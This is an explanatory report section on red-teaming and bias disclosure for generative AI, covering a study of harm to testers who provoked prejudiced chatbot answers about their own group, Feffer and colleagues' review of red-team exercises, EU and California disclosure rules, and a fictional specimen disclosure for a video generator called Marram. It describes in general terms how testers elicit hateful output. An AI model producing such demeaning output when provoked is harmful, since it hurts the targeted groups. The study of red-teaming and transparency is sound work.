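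In sessions of up to 45 minutes, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and built a test around such a parent. Participants also objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it on their own. Someone who had never faced this prejudice might have found the same advice realistic or even kind.

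The study's main contribution is measuring how the work affected the participants. It doesn't show that insiders find more failures, because no graduates of prestigious universities did the same task. The participants also judged their own success and had sample prompts to adapt.

Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, with effect sizes of about 1.1 and 1.0. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (0.7), and their regard for their own group fell (0.5). Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, whose reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a fear that their future might not turn out well. One participant said the chatbot's answers felt "like the whole world is speaking to me".

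Most participants still described the experience positively. They were proud of successful attempts, trusted chatbots less afterwards and hoped their work would protect others. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. People can be harmed and still be willing to continue, and some participants who were proud of their results were also hurt by them.

The average effects could be worse in a less carefully chosen group, because Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. But the distress may have passed quickly, and they didn't follow the participants over time to check. They also had no comparison group testing for prejudice against someone else, so the results can't separate the effect of reading insults about oneself from that of reading insults in general, or of doing a tiring task.

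### The cost to testers

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says researchers had done little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and compares testers with content moderators, who can develop lasting symptoms from repeated exposure to disturbing material. Testers also have to imagine the worst a model could do and then try to make it happen. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that testers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety issue.

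In Punjab, 39% of PLACES students used the project's counsellor, which suggests a demand for support. That is about 47 people if the figure is a share of the 120 who submitted pictures. Some may have gone for reasons unrelated to the pictures, since students don't often get a free counsellor. Rastogi and colleagues budgeted for a counsellor only in Punjab, but at all the sites they warned students about distressing pictures, let them leave at any time, and gave them practical advice and lists of outside help.

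Kim and colleagues went further by letting participants stop at any point with full pay, having researchers trained in counselling watch for distress, and including a rest and a debriefing in each session. The team didn't test which of these measures helped. They also suggest giving testers credit for finding good answers. One participant never got a chatbot to say anything harmful, but was ashamed of having tried repeatedly to make it call *jibangdae* students inferior.

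*STAR*'s results suggest another way to reduce the burden on members of a targeted group. If outsiders are about as good at provoking hate speech, they could write most of the attacks, and members could judge a selection of the results. Members would still see insults about themselves, but they wouldn't have to invent them. By the earlier arithmetic, a panel of five might be enough if each member has an even chance of recognising a failure. This wouldn't work for failures that take local knowledge to provoke, because an outsider who has never heard of Yakshagana wouldn't think to ask a generator for it.

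## What should developers disclose about annotators and testers?

Developers should disclose enough about their filters, raters and testers for outsiders to see where a bias could have entered and who could have noticed it. Researchers have proposed formats for such disclosures since 2018, but the main laws in the EU and California focus on where training data comes from.

### From datasheets to CrowdWorkSheets

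In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting training data the way datasheets document the characteristics and limits of electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, and how they gathered and cleaned the data. They also state who collected the data, such as students or crowd workers, and how much those people were paid. For an image collection, the answers would show that a filter was used, but not necessarily how many pictures of each group it removed.

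In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text. These describe the annotators and the people who wrote or spoke the text, including their age, gender, ethnicity and native language. A reader could then see, for example, that only young Americans had judged which comments were offensive.

*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites both proposals and looks more closely at how annotators' identities affect their labels. *CrowdWorkSheets*, published the next year, turned such concerns into questions for each stage of an annotation project. The questions cover how the team chose annotators, whose perspectives it wanted, what it paid, and whether it analysed disagreement. They also cover how the team combined individual answers into final labels, which would show readers whether a majority vote had hidden a minority's objections.

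All three formats are voluntary and suit fixed, published datasets. A commercial developer usually keeps its data private and changes its filters, raters and reward models between versions, so a single datasheet would soon be out of date.

### Questions for red-teaming

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. Five of the exercises each tested a single company's language model, and the sixth was the public contest at DEF CON.

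The team found no standard for reporting the results. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of harmful output, and only one group released all 38,961 of its attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what they spent on experts. Developers proposed or made fixes, but often gave so little detail that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. None of the exercises led a developer to withhold a model.

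Crowd workers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on topics where harmful output was easy to get. Experts had more time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. The experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. The groups differed in time and access as well as expertise, so these cases can't isolate the effect of who the testers were.

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions to answer before, during and after a test. Before the test, the organisers would explain which version they are testing, which risks they chose and why, and what blind spots the team's make-up might cause. During it, they would record the testers' instructions, time, tools and access. Afterwards, they would report the cost, justify any details they withhold, and name the person responsible for each fix.

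Feffer and colleagues also recommend that reports list major risks that the testers knowingly left out. For a video generator, that list might include skews across many clips. The team hasn't tested whether its questions improve red-teaming and suggests that future work do so.

Feffer and colleagues separate disputed risks, which people define differently (such as hate speech), from agreed risks, which everyone recognises (such as leaks of private data). Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. They consider this emphasis on disputed risks excessive. But stereotypes in pictures are a disputed risk, and for such risks readers especially need to know who did the testing, because whether testers notice a problem depends partly on who they are.

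### What the law requires

None of the rules below requires a developer to publish who labelled its data or who tested its model.

| Rule | Filters | Annotators | Testers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training data summary | Removal of illegal content, and choice of material from large public data sets | General description of human-labelled data | No | Yes |
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | Yes | Not specifically | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | No |
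| EU data governance for high-risk systems (postponed) | Yes, with checks for bias | Labelling process | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Types of labels | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. Regulators could enforce the rule from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

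The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list large public data sets and the websites that supplied the most material. To report the number of pictures, they need only choose a range, such as "more than 1 billion images".

One aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its data is. But developers only have to describe regional or demographic characteristics if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The overall description covers the data after filtering, so readers can't compare it with the data the developer started with.

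The European Commission wanted to protect the "precise manner" in which companies curate data. Developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal material, but the template's section on processing excludes choices made to improve a model's abilities, which probably includes an aesthetic cut-off. However, a developer that used only part of a large public data set must give its general approach to choosing that part. A company that trained on LAION pictures with an aesthetic score above 5 would therefore have to explain its selection, while one that applied the same cut-off to pictures it had scraped itself apparently would not.

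The template requires only a short description, under "other sources", of data that people labelled for the developer and feedback they gave during training. Developers don't have to disclose the number of raters, their countries or their instructions. Machine-written captions don't count as synthetic data, so the template has no required field for them.

The Act also requires technical documentation, which regulators can request. Annex XI covers filtering, methods for detecting bias in the data and, for models that the Act treats as a systemic risk, adversarial testing. Companies can use the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of 13 major developers had signed the whole code, including Google and OpenAI, while Midjourney and Meta had not signed. The code only encourages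 signatories to consider making their documentation public.

Article 10 of the Act sets stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers annotation, labelling and cleaning, and requires developers to examine their data for bias. These rules would normally apply to an image generator only if someone built it into a high-risk system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

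California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information, most of which concern sources, dates, copyright and personal data. The statute also requires developers to describe the types of labels and the purpose of any cleaning, but a developer could probably comply by writing that it had filtered pictures for quality and safety.

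Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it during the case. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judge ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. The case went to an appeals court, and an opinion is expected in late 2026, according to CAIDP's guide to the dispute, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

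### What companies disclose about data workers and outside testers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the fall doesn't reflect only a change in openness.

Two indicators in Stanford CRFM's transparency index concern people who create or label data. One covers disclosing their instructions, and the other covers disclosing their pay, location and labour protections. Midjourney, the only company assessed for an image generator, scored zero on both, and on disclosing how it processes its data, according to the *Midjourney Transparency Report*. OpenAI, which was assessed for its language model o3, also scored zero on both labour indicators, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*. IBM earned points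 on both.

A company could score on both indicators and still reveal little about whose judgements shaped its model. It only has to name countries where at least 25% of its data workers live, and it can earn the point for labour practices by stating that it doesn't know what those practices are. No indicator covers raters' ethnicity, age, languages or agreement with one another, so the index measures openness about working conditions better than openness about raters' perspectives.

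Five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Readers can't tell from a contractor's name how long its staff worked, where they lived or whether they looked for bias.

### A specimen disclosure

The disclosure below, including every number, is invented for a fictional video generator called Marram. It begins with the filters. Marram's developer randomly sampled 100,000 clips that each showed one adult, had people label apparent gender, and recorded which clips passed each filter. Each rate covers only clips that passed the earlier filters.

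| Filter | Clips of women kept | Clips of men kept | Clips from African websites kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Aesthetic score | 52% | 48% | 30% |
| Match with caption | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| All three | 33.5% | 34.9% | 14.4% |

Women's share of the clips falls only from 45% to 44%, but the separate rates for each filter show biases that partly cancel out. The safety filter removes more clips of women, and the aesthetic filter then favours them. If the aesthetic filter prefers young women, the data could lose many older women while women's overall share barely changes, so the developer should also report rates by age and gender together. The share of clips from African websites falls from 2% to 0.8%, mostly because of the aesthetic and caption filters.

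The rest of the disclosure covers people.

| What Marram's developer discloses | Bias or blind spot it could reveal |
|---|---|
| **Raters:** 240 people, of whom 40% live in Kenya, 30% in the Philippines, 20% in the United States and 10% in India. The Americans made 52% of the comparisons. | One country's taste may dominate the reward model despite a varied headcount. |
| **Languages:** All prompts and instructions were in English, which 31% of the raters speak at home. | Nobody judged clips made from prompts in other languages. |
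| **Pay:** Raters earned a fee per comparison, which averaged $3.80 an hour in Kenya and $18 in the United States. They took nine seconds on average. | Quick judgements may favour attractive faces and familiar scenes. |
| **Instructions:** The full text is public and includes "Choose the clip you would rather watch." | The reward model may treat personal taste as quality. |
| **Agreement on stereotypes:** 0.41 among Kenyan raters and 0.29 between them and the others, where 0 is chance. In 310 of 6,000 clips, most Kenyans saw a stereotype but most raters overall did not. | A majority vote may hide a view that one group shares. |
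| **Testers:** 14 employees and 22 outsiders, whom the company found through an open call and two universities. Employees worked 1,300 of the 1,900 hours, and the three testers in Ghana worked 40. | Few people had time to look for local failures. |
| **Scope:** Sexual content, violence, stereotypes and local customs in single clips. Nobody tested for skews across many clips or for stereotypes about disability. | These kinds of bias may exist without anyone having looked. |
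| **Independence:** The company paid the outsiders. They may publish their findings after 90 days without its approval. | Restrictions on publishing could keep a known bias out of sight. |
| **Results:** Testers reported 354 cases of banned content, and engineers fixed 301. They reported 58 stereotypes or broken customs, and engineers fixed nine. | The company may know about a bias and leave it in place. |

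Marram's Kenyan raters have a group association index of 1.4 (the ratio of the agreement figures, 0.41/0.29), about as high as that of DIVE's most cohesive group, so the developer has a reason to examine those 310 clips separately.

The last row shows that engineers fixed 85% of the banned-content cases but only 16% of those involving stereotypes or broken customs. Neglect could explain the gap, but some broken customs have no obvious fix, such as the Ga fisherman at sea on a Tuesday. The developer should explain why each open case remains unfixed and ask the tester who reported a failure to check the fix.

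Outsiders could use these figures to choose specific questions to investigate, but couldn't prove from them what caused a bias in the clips. The developer could test the American raters' influence, for example, by training a second, otherwise identical reward model that gives each country equal weight.

### Privacy and harassment

Detailed figures could make individual raters identifiable. If Marram's developer broke down its 240 raters by four countries, two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, the resulting 120 categories would average two people each. A colleague could then work out who had a particular background or had rated unusually harshly.

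Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a separate table for each characteristic and hiding small counts. They would have to merge groups or hide at least two counts, because anyone who knows the total could work out a single hidden count by subtracting the others.

A table that leaves out small groups to protect their members doesn't show whether the company employed nine disabled raters or none. Reporting "1 to 9" would distinguish those cases, but it still wouldn't show how little work those people did.

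Naming annotators and testers could expose them to harassment, which is a reason not to require it. The Gemini controversy showed how much anger the depiction of race can provoke, and the public could blame a named tester for managers' decisions. Some testers may want credit, so companies could let them choose whether to be named. Names also reveal less about possible blind spots than the hours testers worked and the instructions they received, as OpenAI's list of Sora's testers showed.

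Anonymity makes it harder to check that the testers were independent. A company could name the organisations that supplied them and let an outside auditor confirm the details.

### Trade secrets and attackers

xAI argued that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). When the judge refused to suspend the law, the order criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. That dispute concerns data sets, so it doesn't settle how much protection rating instructions or filter settings deserve.

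The objection is stronger for some details than for others. A competitor could copy a carefully tuned filter or a set of rating instructions, but it would learn much less from knowing that a filter kept 92% of the clips of women and 97% of those of men, or that most raters lived in Kenya. Companies could publish such information and keep the filter's code private.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, so a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. A company that sells image generator subscriptions to the public may gain less from being open.

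Confidential access would let an auditor check what the company doesn't publish. The auditor could examine individual ratings and a sample of the rejected clips, recalculate the published figures and report any errors. One indicator in the index is whether an outsider has direct access to the training data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the group of five indicators that includes it. The auditor would need a contract that allowed it to publish unfavourable results, because the company would probably be paying for the audit.

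Developers also worry about helping attackers. Publishing a prompt that reliably produces banned videos is dangerous until engineers have fixed the fault. Google told the index's researchers that details about training data could help people plant harmful material in it. Neither concern justifies hiding that 90% of the CEOs a model depicts are men, because that figure doesn't help anyone get past a safeguard. Developers could publish findings about representation immediately and delay details of other failures.

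### Diversity without influence

A company could recruit a few people from many countries, publish an impressive headcount and ignore what they report. Marram's testers in Ghana worked 40 of 1,900 hours, so listing Ghana among the testers' countries would exaggerate how thoroughly anyone had tested for failures there. Even a larger group might have little effect if its members had no say in the instructions or were always outvoted.

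Developers should report what share of the hours and ratings each group contributed and how many of its reports led to a change. Companies could manipulate these numbers, for example by fixing many trivial failures and leaving a serious one. Publishing the unresolved reports, with the testers' own descriptions if they consent, would make this harder. Testers also need to report to someone who can delay a release. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep a company's own staff from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to block it.
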